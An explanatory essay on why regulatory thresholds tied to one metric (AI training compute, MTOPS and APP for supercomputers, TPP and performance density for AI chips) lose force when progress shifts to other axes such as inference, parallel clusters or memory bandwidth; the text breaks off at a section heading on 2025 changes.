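# When Progress in Computing and AI Shifts to a New Path: The Limits of Rules Tied to One Metric

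## What does a rule tied to one metric assume?

Governments regulate some kinds of computing by attaching legal duties to a number. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, once its developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. American export controls on AI chips have similarly used thresholds for chip performance. Officials like such numbers because anyone can check them. But a fixed number is useful only while the quantity it refers to still matters, and engineers have several times run out of one way to improve computers and switched to another.

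A scaling axis is an input or design quantity that developers increase to get more performance, such as a processor's clock speed or the amount of training data. An axis stalls when increasing it further adds little performance or takes too many resources. Developers can still make progress through substitution, reaching the same capability with less of one input and more of another. A farmer who runs short of land can often get the same harvest with more fertiliser, up to a point.

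Regulators can rarely measure directly what worries them, so they choose a capability proxy, a measurable quantity that stands for what a system can do. The threshold is the number at which the rule begins to apply. The trigger is the whole legal condition that starts an obligation: what officials measure, how they count it, and the threshold. Two laws can share a threshold of 10^25 operations and still cover different models if one counts a kind of computation that the other leaves out.

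### Counting computation

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures a total, as kilometres measure a distance, while FLOP per second measures a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP per second. In a week it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so performing 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 such chips. Because the amounts differ so widely, researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, using the base-10 logarithm (log10). The log10 of 10^25 is 25, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude higher.

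Developers build a model in stages. Pretraining comes first and has usually been the largest stage. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text or other data over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Post-training then shapes and extends the model's abilities through methods such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. Training compute is the total number of operations used in these stages, though laws differ on which operations they include.

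Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a question. Developers pay for training once, but whoever runs the model pays for inference at every use. Inference scaling means using more inference on each task, by letting the model write out a long chain of reasoning or by generating many attempts and keeping the best. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes inference at deployment, when the model serves a request, from inference during training, when a developer uses a model's best outputs, which are expensive to produce, as training data. A law might count inference that produces training data as training, but it is much less likely to count inference after release.

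Training compute became the favoured proxy for good reasons. Researchers had found scaling laws, regular relationships between the compute and data used in training and the model's prediction error, or loss. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is tight, and they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They still defend it, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also roughly tracks cost, so rules based on it spare small firms. Writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, add that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. At that time, more compute meant a larger model trained on more data,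 and fairly reliably a better one.

### The argument, and where it can break

The worry about such rules comes down to four premises:

1. A scaling axis stalls.
2. Developers move their effort to another axis.
3. The rule measures only the axis that stalled.
4. So capability can grow without starting the obligation.

The last line reads like a conclusion, but it follows from the other three only if the new axis can raise capability far enough without more of the old one. It should therefore count as a premise too, and any of the four can be false.

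Whether an axis has stalled is often unclear at the time. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) starts from press reports that leading laboratories had gained only modestly from pretraining runs well beyond the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that compute for the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, with no hard limit in chips or energy before about 2030. A stall can also end. Ord notes that if the cause was a shortage of good training text, text written by models could let pretraining grow again.

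Of the four, the movement of effort is the best supported for AI today. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. But the movement can be partial. Ord expects this extra compute to help most where solutions can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming, so a rule about some other ability may remain nearly as effective.

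What a rule measures depends on its wording. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the AI Act's threshold, a since-revoked American executive order and the UK's non-statutory code of practice, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. But "training compute" is a broader measure than "pretraining compute". A recital of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data (training data made by a model), and the Commission may also designate a model on other criteria. Such a rule still covers at least some of the effort that moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but it misses effort that moves to deployment. A rule that counts only operations can also miss progress in hardware. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* data show the capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, against 2.6-fold for compute capacity, and such a rule would capture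 only the smaller increase.

The remaining claim, that capability escapes the obligation, fails if the developers who lead on the new axis also stay ahead on the old one, and there is evidence that they tend to. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best performance developers reached after post-training rose steadily with pretraining compute, which suggests that post-training builds on a large pretraining run more than it replaces one. The largest runs have also probably passed 10^26 FLOP already. The European duties apply to those models however much inference anyone adds, so the claim applies mainly to models below the threshold.

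### Three ways a number loses its meaning

People who complain that a threshold is out of date may have quite different things in mind, and the remedies differ.

Better algorithms get more capability out of each operation, so the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. Estimates of this drop in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the slow end, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about two years; at the fast end, after about seven months. Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold, although Heim and Koessler point out that this brings smaller and poorer developers under the rule.

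If effort moves to another input, lowering the threshold helps much less, because the growth is in a quantity that the rule omits or measures poorly. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue that periodic updates could handle progress in pretraining algorithms but probably not a change in the training process, since nobody yet knows how much capability each new method yields per operation.

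A manufacturer can also design a product to fit the number. Many European motorcycle licences change at 125 cubic centimetres, and many motorcycles are sold with engines of 124 or 125. Some proxies are easier to design around than others. Heim and Koessler warn that a company could build a model that scores badly on a standard test but keeps the underlying ability, and that developers can remove some of a model's parameters, the learned numbers inside it, without necessarily weakening it. They consider training compute more robust, because with a given method less compute makes a worse model. That protection weakens as substitutes for training improve.

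Developers fit a product to a number only when a rule sets one, but efficiency gains and shifts of effort would happen without any rule, as ordinary effects of engineering and cost. From outside, it can be hard to tell an efficiency gain from a shift of effort. The *International AI Safety Report* cites GPT-5 as an example of algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, and it does better on a range of tests. Some of that gain presumably came from heavier post-training and longer reasoning, which would make GPT-5 an example of a shift of effort as well.

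### Two errors and an invented example

A trigger can make two kinds of error. It can miss a system that the rule was meant to cover, or raise a false alarm by covering a system that poses little of the risk in question. If the proxy stays the same, lowering the threshold misses fewer systems but causes more false alarms. Reducing both errors requires a better proxy or a second test after the first. A false alarm does little harm if the developer only has to send a notification, but a lot if the developer has to stop work, which is why Heim and Koessler would pair crude proxies with light requirements.

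A made-up formula shows how substitution produces both errors at once. Suppose that

score = log10(training compute) + 0.7 × log10(inference compute)

where training is in FLOP and inference is a multiple of some standard amount per task. The formula is an invention for illustration and describes no real system. Its shape and its weight of 0.7 follow a rule of thumb that Ord proposed for expressing extra inference as equivalent pretraining.

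If training falls tenfold, the first term falls by 1. To restore the score, inference has to grow by a factor x such that 0.7 × log10(x) = 1, so x = 10^(1/0.7), or about 27. All the pairs of training and inference that give the same score form an iso-capability curve, and a developer can choose any point on it.

Suppose a regulator is concerned about systems that score 25.5 or more, and its rule applies to any system trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The four systems below, like the formula, are invented.

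| System | Training (FLOP) | Inference per task | Score | Above the threshold? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^25 | 1 | 25.7 | Yes | Correctly covered |
| B | 5 × 10^24 | 27 | 25.7 | No | Missed system |
| C | 2 × 10^25 | 1 | 25.3 | Yes | False alarm |
| D | 5 × 10^24 | 1 | 24.7 | No | Correctly left out |

A threshold on training alone groups A with C and B with D, but by score A belongs with B. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because C has more training than B and a lower score. B and D could even be the same model, run with a lot of inference in one case and little in the other. Ord sees a difficulty with adding inference to the count, because present thresholds identify dangerous models, while the revised one would depend on how somebody uses the model.

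The table also leaves out System B's extra inference compute. B takes 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP less than A to train, but if the standard amount of inference is 10^15 FLOP per task, it uses an extra 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP on every task, which cancels the saving after about 1.7 billion tasks. A company with a mass-market product would probably rather train the bigger model, but someone with a few thousand important tasks would not. Ord expects very large inference multipliers to appear first in the second kind of use.

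The weight on inference matters a good deal. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI might affect the economy, multiplies training compute by inference compute raised to the power 1/m. Taking logarithms gives the invented formula, with 1/m as the weight. Epoch AI's researchers put m between 1 and 2, so offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes 10 to 100 times more inference compute.

Real curves also flatten, which the formula does not account for. Under the formula, a training run a thousand times smaller could catch up by using about 19,000 times the inference, and enough inference could make up for any cut in training. *GATE* caps this exchange because the techniques known so far, even in combination, rarely extend it beyond a few orders of magnitude. If a task is too hard for the model, more inference does not help. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future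 of Training Compute Thresholds*, found such plateaus in test scores from every period he examined, though on most of the tests newer models could use more inference before reaching one.

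## How did computing advance after clock speeds stalled, and what did parallelism do to export controls?

Until the mid-2000s, the simplest way to make a computer faster was to raise its clock speed, the number of steps its processor takes each second. When clock speeds stopped rising, manufacturers turned to parallelism, which means doing many calculations at once. Parallelism had already caused problems for American export controls about ten years earlier, while clock speeds were still climbing. The controls limited the speed of a single computer, and in the 1990s people learned to link ordinary computers into faster ones.

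### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor consists of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Each time a transistor switches, it fills or empties a small store of electric charge. The energy this takes depends on the size of the store, or capacitance (C), and on the square of the voltage (V). The clock frequency (f) sets how many times a second it can happen. So the power that a transistor draws is proportional to

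C × V² × f

Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and a small piece of silicon can shed only so much.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by the same proportion and lower the voltage to match. According to KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*, a typical generation made transistors about 30% smaller and 40% faster. With that change, capacitance and voltage each fall to 0.7 of their old values, and frequency rises to 1.4 times its old value. Power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times frequency, so each transistor draws about half as much power as before (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.48). Each transistor also takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit in the same space, each running 40% faster, and the chip gets no hotter. Engineers call this pattern Dennard scaling.

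Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when switched off, and the leak grows very quickly as designers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling* reports that manufacturers had difficulty going below about 1 volt, and that the insulating layer inside the transistor leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

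| Change in one generation | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock raised | Voltage fixed, clock held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Area per transistor | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Heat per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

With the voltage fixed, raising clock speeds at the old pace would have doubled the heat from each square millimetre every generation. Even at a constant clock speed, that heat rises by 40% per generation, which is one reason designers now leave part of a chip idle at any moment.

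Clock speeds stopped climbing abruptly. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study of computer exports, recorded a rise from 20 megahertz (million cycles a second) around 1989 to 200–300 megahertz in 1995. By the mid-2000s desktop processors ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz, more than ten times faster than in 1995. Speeds have stayed roughly there since, and the best consumer chips of 2026 still peak at single-digit gigahertz, according to *Why CPU clock speeds stopped climbing*. Accounts of when Dennard scaling broke down vary between 2005 and 2007.

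Transistors kept shrinking after clock speeds stalled. In 2007 manufacturers redesigned the leaking insulator with materials such as hafnium oxide, and the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Manufacturers could no longer use the smaller transistors to run one processor faster, so they put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

### What more cores can and cannot replace

Desktop chips went from one core to two, then four, then dozens. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, do far more work in parallel. Engineers first built them to calculate the colours of millions of pixels, which means repeating the same calculation for each one, so a GPU has many simple arithmetic units and little hardware for speeding up a single stream of instructions. The A100, the Nvidia chip that performs 312 trillion FLOP per second, runs at about 1.4 gigahertz, slower than a good desktop processor of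 2005, but it does some 220,000 operations in every clock cycle.

A faster clock speeds up almost any program. Extra cores help only with work that can be split up, and Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the difference. If p is the share of a program's running time that can be split and N is the number of cores, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on one core, and 95 of those minutes are work that can be split evenly among cores. On 64 cores, the 95 minutes shrink to about 1.5 and the other 5 stay the same, so the program takes about 6.5 minutes and runs about 15 times faster. With 1,024 cores it runs less than 20 times faster, and no number of cores can get past 20, because the other 5 minutes cannot be split. If only half the program can be split, it can run at most twice as fast. If 99.9% can be split, 64 cores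 make it about 60 times faster.

Amdahl's law somewhat understates the gain from adding cores because it assumes the problem stays the same size. Goodman and colleagues observed that engineers with a more powerful computer usually enlarge the problem, for instance by simulating an aircraft on a finer grid. The part that can be split tends to grow with the problem, while the rest grows much less. John Gustafson expressed this in an alternative formula in 1988. If the part that cannot be split takes 5% of the running time on the 64-core machine, the machine does about 61 times as much work as one core would in the same time. Neural networks suit this kind of growth well. Training one mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which splits into many independent sums, and a bigger model has more of them.

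Parallelism made up for stalled clock speeds almost completely for some tasks and hardly at all for others. Amdahl's law leaves out the time that processors spend sending each other data, which was central to the argument about export controls.

### A limit in MTOPS

The United States had restricted computer sales to communist countries since the 1940s, and from 1949 it coordinated with its allies through a committee called CoCom. Until the mid-1980s the controls covered nearly all computers. Then factories in many countries began making millions of personal computers, too many for officials to track, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on machines such as the IBM PC-XT. Supercomputers remained controlled. The United States and Japan, the two main makers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports, and for seven years they used a list that named the ten or so fastest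 machines.

In 1990 CoCom adopted a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which rates computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula adjusts the speed of each processing element for the length of the numbers that element handles, then combines the elements into one figure, with a small allowance for how fast data moves inside the machine. It uses only hardware specifications, as CoCom's members wanted, because the result of running a test program would depend on the software. In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed to treat any machine of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer.

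An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested an index instead. By early 1993 Silicon Graphics was building workstations above the limit, and an employee raised this with President Clinton when he visited the company. The limit then rose repeatedly. The table draws on Goodman and colleagues; *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors; and McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a briefing for Congress. From 1996 the government sorted countries into tiers by risk, and the table's figures from that year on are for tier 3, which included China, Russia and India.

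| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilian users |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. Officials mostly set it to match computers whose spread they could not stop. In August 2000 industry expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so officials raised the tier 3 limit to 28,000. The jump to 190,000 reportedly matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, well above the level at which a Chinese military buyer had needed a licence in 1996.

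Goodman and colleagues had argued that a useful threshold must lie between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the speed of the fastest machine sold so widely that governments cannot keep track of it, so a lower limit is unenforceable. The ceiling is the lowest speed at which the military tasks that worry the government become possible, so a higher limit would allow exports of machines that can perform them. In mid-1995 they put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. They found groups of military tasks starting at about 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, so there was still a gap between floor and ceiling. The gap was closing, though new and more demanding tasks could widen it again.

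The government kept raising the export limit to keep up with widely available computers and paid much less attention to the computing power that military uses required. GAO found that the President's report on the August 2000 change covered 22 of the 172 known military uses that ran on machines up to the new limit. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO also asked for a more thorough analysis after the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002.

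### Ordinary computers, linked together

Parallelism helped raise the floor. In 1988 Silicon Graphics began selling a workstation with several processors sharing one memory. Sun followed in 1992, and by 1995 every workstation maker had such a model. A machine's CTP rating covered only its configuration when it left the factory. Owners could later add processor boards without the maker's help, and many machines were sold through dealers, so nobody could be sure of a given machine's configuration.

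Clusters were harder to control. A cluster is a set of separate computers joined by a network, with software that divides the work among them. The rules applied to individual computers, and each machine in a cluster could be well below the limit. Ordinary network equipment and free software were enough to build one. Meanwhile, clock speeds were rising faster than ever, so each new generation of processors made a cluster of the same size more powerful.

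Russia, China and India, which were all under the controls, could not make the fastest chips, so their engineers tried to compensate by using many slower ones together. India had bought a Cray supercomputer for its weather service in 1986, on terms that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Partly because of such terms, Indian engineers built their own machines from commercially available chips. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which had 64 processors and a peak speed of 1.5 billion FLOP per second.

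In 1995 Goodman and colleagues judged clusters too weak to set the floor for export controls. The networks joining workstations were 10 to 100 times worse at moving data than the connections inside an integrated machine. Clusters of up to about 16 workstations did well when the processors rarely had to exchange results, as in image analysis or drawing a scene by tracing rays of light. They did badly at weather prediction, where the state of each patch of air depends on its neighbours at every step.

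Five years later GAO called the controls ineffective. The limit was 28,000 MTOPS, but people had built clusters of readily available parts rated at up to about 70,000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reported that clustering added only 10–30% to the cost of the computers, and warned that ignoring it led to "a false sense of security". Clemson University had a cluster, and so did the Nehru Centre in India, a tier 3 country. Staff at the Los Alamos laboratory pointed out that a cluster is harder to run than to build, since without a vendor's software people have to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

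Comparing 70,000 with 28,000 overstates the case. GAO's report calls MTOPS an invalid measure and says that multiplying one machine's rating by the number of processors is inaccurate for a cluster, because it ignores the time spent handing out tasks and exchanging results. Livermore estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best integrated parallel machines. If that ratio holds for machines with equal ratings, a 70,000 MTOPS cluster performed like an integrated machine rated at about 23,000, slightly below the new limit. But clusters were growing so fast that they would have passed the limit within a year or two anyway. Officials and manufacturers now wanted to replace MTOPS, which depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly it could fetch data from memory.

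Replacing the metric was difficult. A Commerce Department advisory committee looked at three substitutes. Counting processors would have been simple, but engineers disagreed on what counted as one. A ratio based on power consumption varied with the size of the box. Results from a standard test program changed with the operating system, and some in industry said designers would find ways around any test. None of the three covered clusters. Other experts proposed controlling the network equipment, but firms worldwide were making it cheaply.

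In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls for lack of a meaningful measure, but he kept them because a 1997 law required it. In *Fact Sheet on Export Controls on High Performance Computers*, posted to a mailing list for cluster builders, Lindahl (2001) noted that the announcement left cluster software uncontrolled, even though a country such as Iraq could use it to build a machine above the limit.

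### Adjusted Peak Performance

The new measure came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of 40 countries that had replaced CoCom in 1996. Its members agreed on the measure in December 2005, and the United States adopted it the following April. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained CTP's flaws. The old formula counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do quickly for sound and video, so it overstated their scientific performance by up to a factor of two. It also rated a collection of cheap processors on a par with a specialised vector supercomputer, a machine that applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers.

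Adjusted Peak Performance, or APP, counts only additions and multiplications of long (64-bit) numbers, the kind that scientific simulation needs, and gives processors different weights:

APP = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

The licensing limit became 0.75 weighted teraflops, a unit that adjusts a machine's peak speed for the type of processor it uses. A vector machine reached the limit at a peak of about 0.83 trillion FLOP per second, and a machine with ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion.

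The new formula did not bring clusters under control. The Bureau chose a threshold of 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters of commodity parts were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. It aimed the rule at special-order machines that few companies made and that governments could still track. This kept controls on machines that clusters could not yet replace well and dropped them where clusters already could. The formula's weight for ordinary processors is an average, which the Bureau called "a rough approximation", and no single weight can be right for both image analysis and weather prediction.

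The clock-speed stall played a small part in the history of these controls. The Wassenaar members set a separate, lower limit for technology and software at 0.04 weighted teraflops, based on manufacturers' forecasts of the chips they would be making by the end of 2007. The Bureau's example was a two-core, 4-gigahertz Itanium processor, but Intel never sold an Itanium that fast.

The APP threshold has also needed updating. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, which reprints the American rule, reports that the Wassenaar members raised it after their December 2009 meeting, and the firm's later notices record further increases after the 2011 and 2015 meetings. American export rules, including the controls on AI chips since 2022, still use peak arithmetic speed.

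### What the controls still achieved

Goodman and colleagues thought the policy had worked remarkably well during the Cold War, when they could find few cases of an adversary secretly obtaining and using a Western supercomputer. In the 1990s the controls still had some effect on access to large single machines. In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO said the Stanford study lacked the evidence for its claim that fast computers had become uncontrollable. In testimony the same month, GAO said that tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that the machines Russia, China and India built themselves probably had limited ability. GAO judged the controls more harshly in 2000, mainly because of clusters, which its 1998 findings on foreign suppliers did not address.

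Governments could also sometimes get a computer returned or moved after an unlicensed sale. A Chinese military research institute in Changsha obtained a Sun computer without a licence in 1997, and it was back in the United States by November. Russia acquired 16 IBM computers for the nuclear weapons centre at Sarov and, after two years of negotiation, agreed to move them to a civilian computing centre. Congress responded to such sales with the 1997 law, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping fast computers to countries of concern, as GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* describes. Inspections of delivered computers fell behind. In January 2002 a Commerce official told Congress that about 700 were waiting, though some were for computers that no longer needed a licence.

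Some computing tasks are hard to split up, and a Defense Department official told GAO that some military problems could not run on clusters. Industry experts estimated the whole market for the specialised machines that could handle them at about 300 a year. A market that small is much easier to monitor than one with millions of customers. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) concluded that controls on hardware were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

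For everything else, the controls caused delay at best. Countries that had to do without Western supercomputers paid more, waited longer, and got no training or repairs from the maker. The 1995 study predicted that their own machines would trail American ones by at least several months, and probably by years for the most advanced. It is hard to say how much of that lag the controls caused. Russian computer research was collapsing for lack of money in the same years, and American security agencies gave few answers when asked, for the 1998 study, which countries could make good use of fast computers.

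## Why have limits on AI chips been rewritten so often?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most powerful AI chips to China, and officials have revised the terms every year since. Some revisions were political, as one administration tightened the controls and the next loosened some of them, partly to support American sales. Others had technical causes. How well a chip suits AI depends on how fast it calculates, reads its memory and exchanges data with other chips. Officials limited only some of these speeds, so Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designed chips for China that stayed within the limits but were fast in the ways the limits didn't cover.

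### How chips grew past the size of one die

Chip makers print circuits by projecting light through a patterned plate, the reticle, onto a disc of silicon, which they then cut into pieces called dies. Standard machines can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure, so a single die can be no larger than 858 square millimetres. Engineers call this the reticle limit. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, was already close to the limit, with a die of 814 square millimetres. The newest machines print finer detail but expose only half the area, so the limit may fall.

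Large dies are also expensive, because a single flaw can ruin one. If flaws fall at random and average one per 1,000 square millimetres, about 44% of dies the size of the H100's have no flaw, compared with 67% of dies half that size. Makers save many flawed dies by switching off the damaged part. Nvidia, for example, sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing units enabled.

As die area neared its limit, designers began to put several dies in one package. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, has two nearly full-size dies. The connection between them carries 10 terabytes (trillion bytes) a second, fast enough for software to treat them as one chip. Designers also moved memory into the package. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor. Each stack has about a thousand data wires, compared with 64 in an ordinary memory module.

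Chip designers also began using shorter numbers. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit number and half the time to move, and the circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers is much smaller. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors well, so AI chips now often calculate with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers.

Finally, manufacturers began to build a whole cabinet as one machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 processors, each able to exchange data with any other at 1.8 terabytes a second. Clusters in the 1990s lost much of their speed to slow networks, but most of that loss disappears inside the cabinet.

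### Total Processing Performance and performance density

American officials rate AI chips by Total Processing Performance, or TPP. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. AI chips spend most of their time on multiply-accumulate steps, each of which is one multiplication and one addition, so the legal formula is

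TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bit length

If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The speed used must be the one for dense data. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed for sparse data, in which many of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip.

Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers with sparsity, or 989.5 trillion without it. Multiplying the figure without sparsity by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. At 8 bits the H100 runs twice as fast, and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832. Halving the number of bits therefore doubles the FLOP per second but leaves TPP unchanged. The H20, which Nvidia later designed for China, runs at 148 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers without sparsity, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368.

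Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count, so a manufacturer cannot lower the figure by adding cheap, older dies. The H100's density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4. The H20's die is the same size, and its density is 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9.

The table gives both measures for the main Nvidia chips in this history, along with two speeds that neither measure includes. The link is the chip's fast connection to other processors. The A100 and A800 figures are for the versions with 80 gigabytes of memory.

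| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link (gigabytes/s) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

### October 2022: arithmetic and links

The original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to export a chip to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also reached 4,800 on the measure of computing performance that officials later renamed TPP. Officials would normally refuse the licence. The A100 slightly exceeded the performance threshold and exactly met the data-transfer threshold.

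The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so lowering either speed enough exempted a chip. Nvidia lowered the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and the H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the originals. The H800 needed no licence, although it calculated about three times as fast as the A100, which did need one.

A slow link hurts training because the processors have to exchange results constantly, but good software can recover much of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, to manage communication and make better use of the slower links.

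### October 2023: arithmetic and density

A year later officials concluded that chips outside the rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link condition, as the National Law Review noted, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to restrict a chip. This covered the A800 and H800. The new rule also added performance density as a criterion, because buyers might combine many smaller chips into something equally powerful.

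| Group | A data-centre chip belongs to it if it has |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a (licence, normally refused for China) | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b (exporter notifies officials, who have 25 days to object) | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with density from 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to 5.92 |

Density matters because the reticle limit caps the size of a single die. To stay outside both groups, a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs a density below 3.2, and therefore more than 750 square millimetres of silicon, which is nearly a full-size die. Above 2,400, the density has to be below 1.6, so the chip needs more than 1,500 square millimetres, or about two full-size dies. A chip just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres. A single die could therefore provide at most about 15% of the H100's TPP without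 coming under the rule. The H20's TPP of 2,368 was 99% of that maximum. Nvidia used as much advanced silicon in each H20 as in each H100, and Chinese buyers needed nearly seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic of one H100.

Officials exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming processors, provided their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card had a TPP of about 5,300, and the company replaced it in China with the RTX 4090 D, at about 4,700.

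The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to many countries besides China. Officials had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The rule did not cover renting access to chips, but the Bureau asked cloud companies for comments on further regulation.

### What the H20 could still do

The rules limited arithmetic performance but not memory, and they no longer limited the links between chips. The H20's link ran at 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's. The H20 also had more memory than the H100, 96 gigabytes against 80, and about 19% more memory bandwidth.

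A chip runs a language model in two steps. It first processes all the tokens (word fragments) in the user's prompt together, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast it can do arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, fetching the model's parameters from memory again for each token.

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, fills 70 gigabytes. A chip must read all of it to write each token, so with a single user the H100 can write at most about 48 tokens a second and the H20 about 57. Arithmetic speed hardly matters here, because a token takes about 140 billion operations and the H20 can perform enough 8-bit operations for some 2,100 tokens a second.

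With many users the comparison changes, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for every user's next token. By this rough estimate, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. The estimate leaves out each user's conversation history, which the chip also has to store and reread. With the model loaded, the H20 has 26 gigabytes free for histories and the H100 has 10, which limits how many users the H100 can serve at once. Long prompts favour the H100, whose peak arithmetic is almost seven times as fast.

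So the 2023 limits greatly hampered Chinese buyers in training models, but hampered them much less, and sometimes not at all, in inference, when a model generates answers. Officials had aimed the limits at training, and such limits cover less of what makes a model capable as developers get more of its ability from inference.

### Memory, and the reversals of 2025

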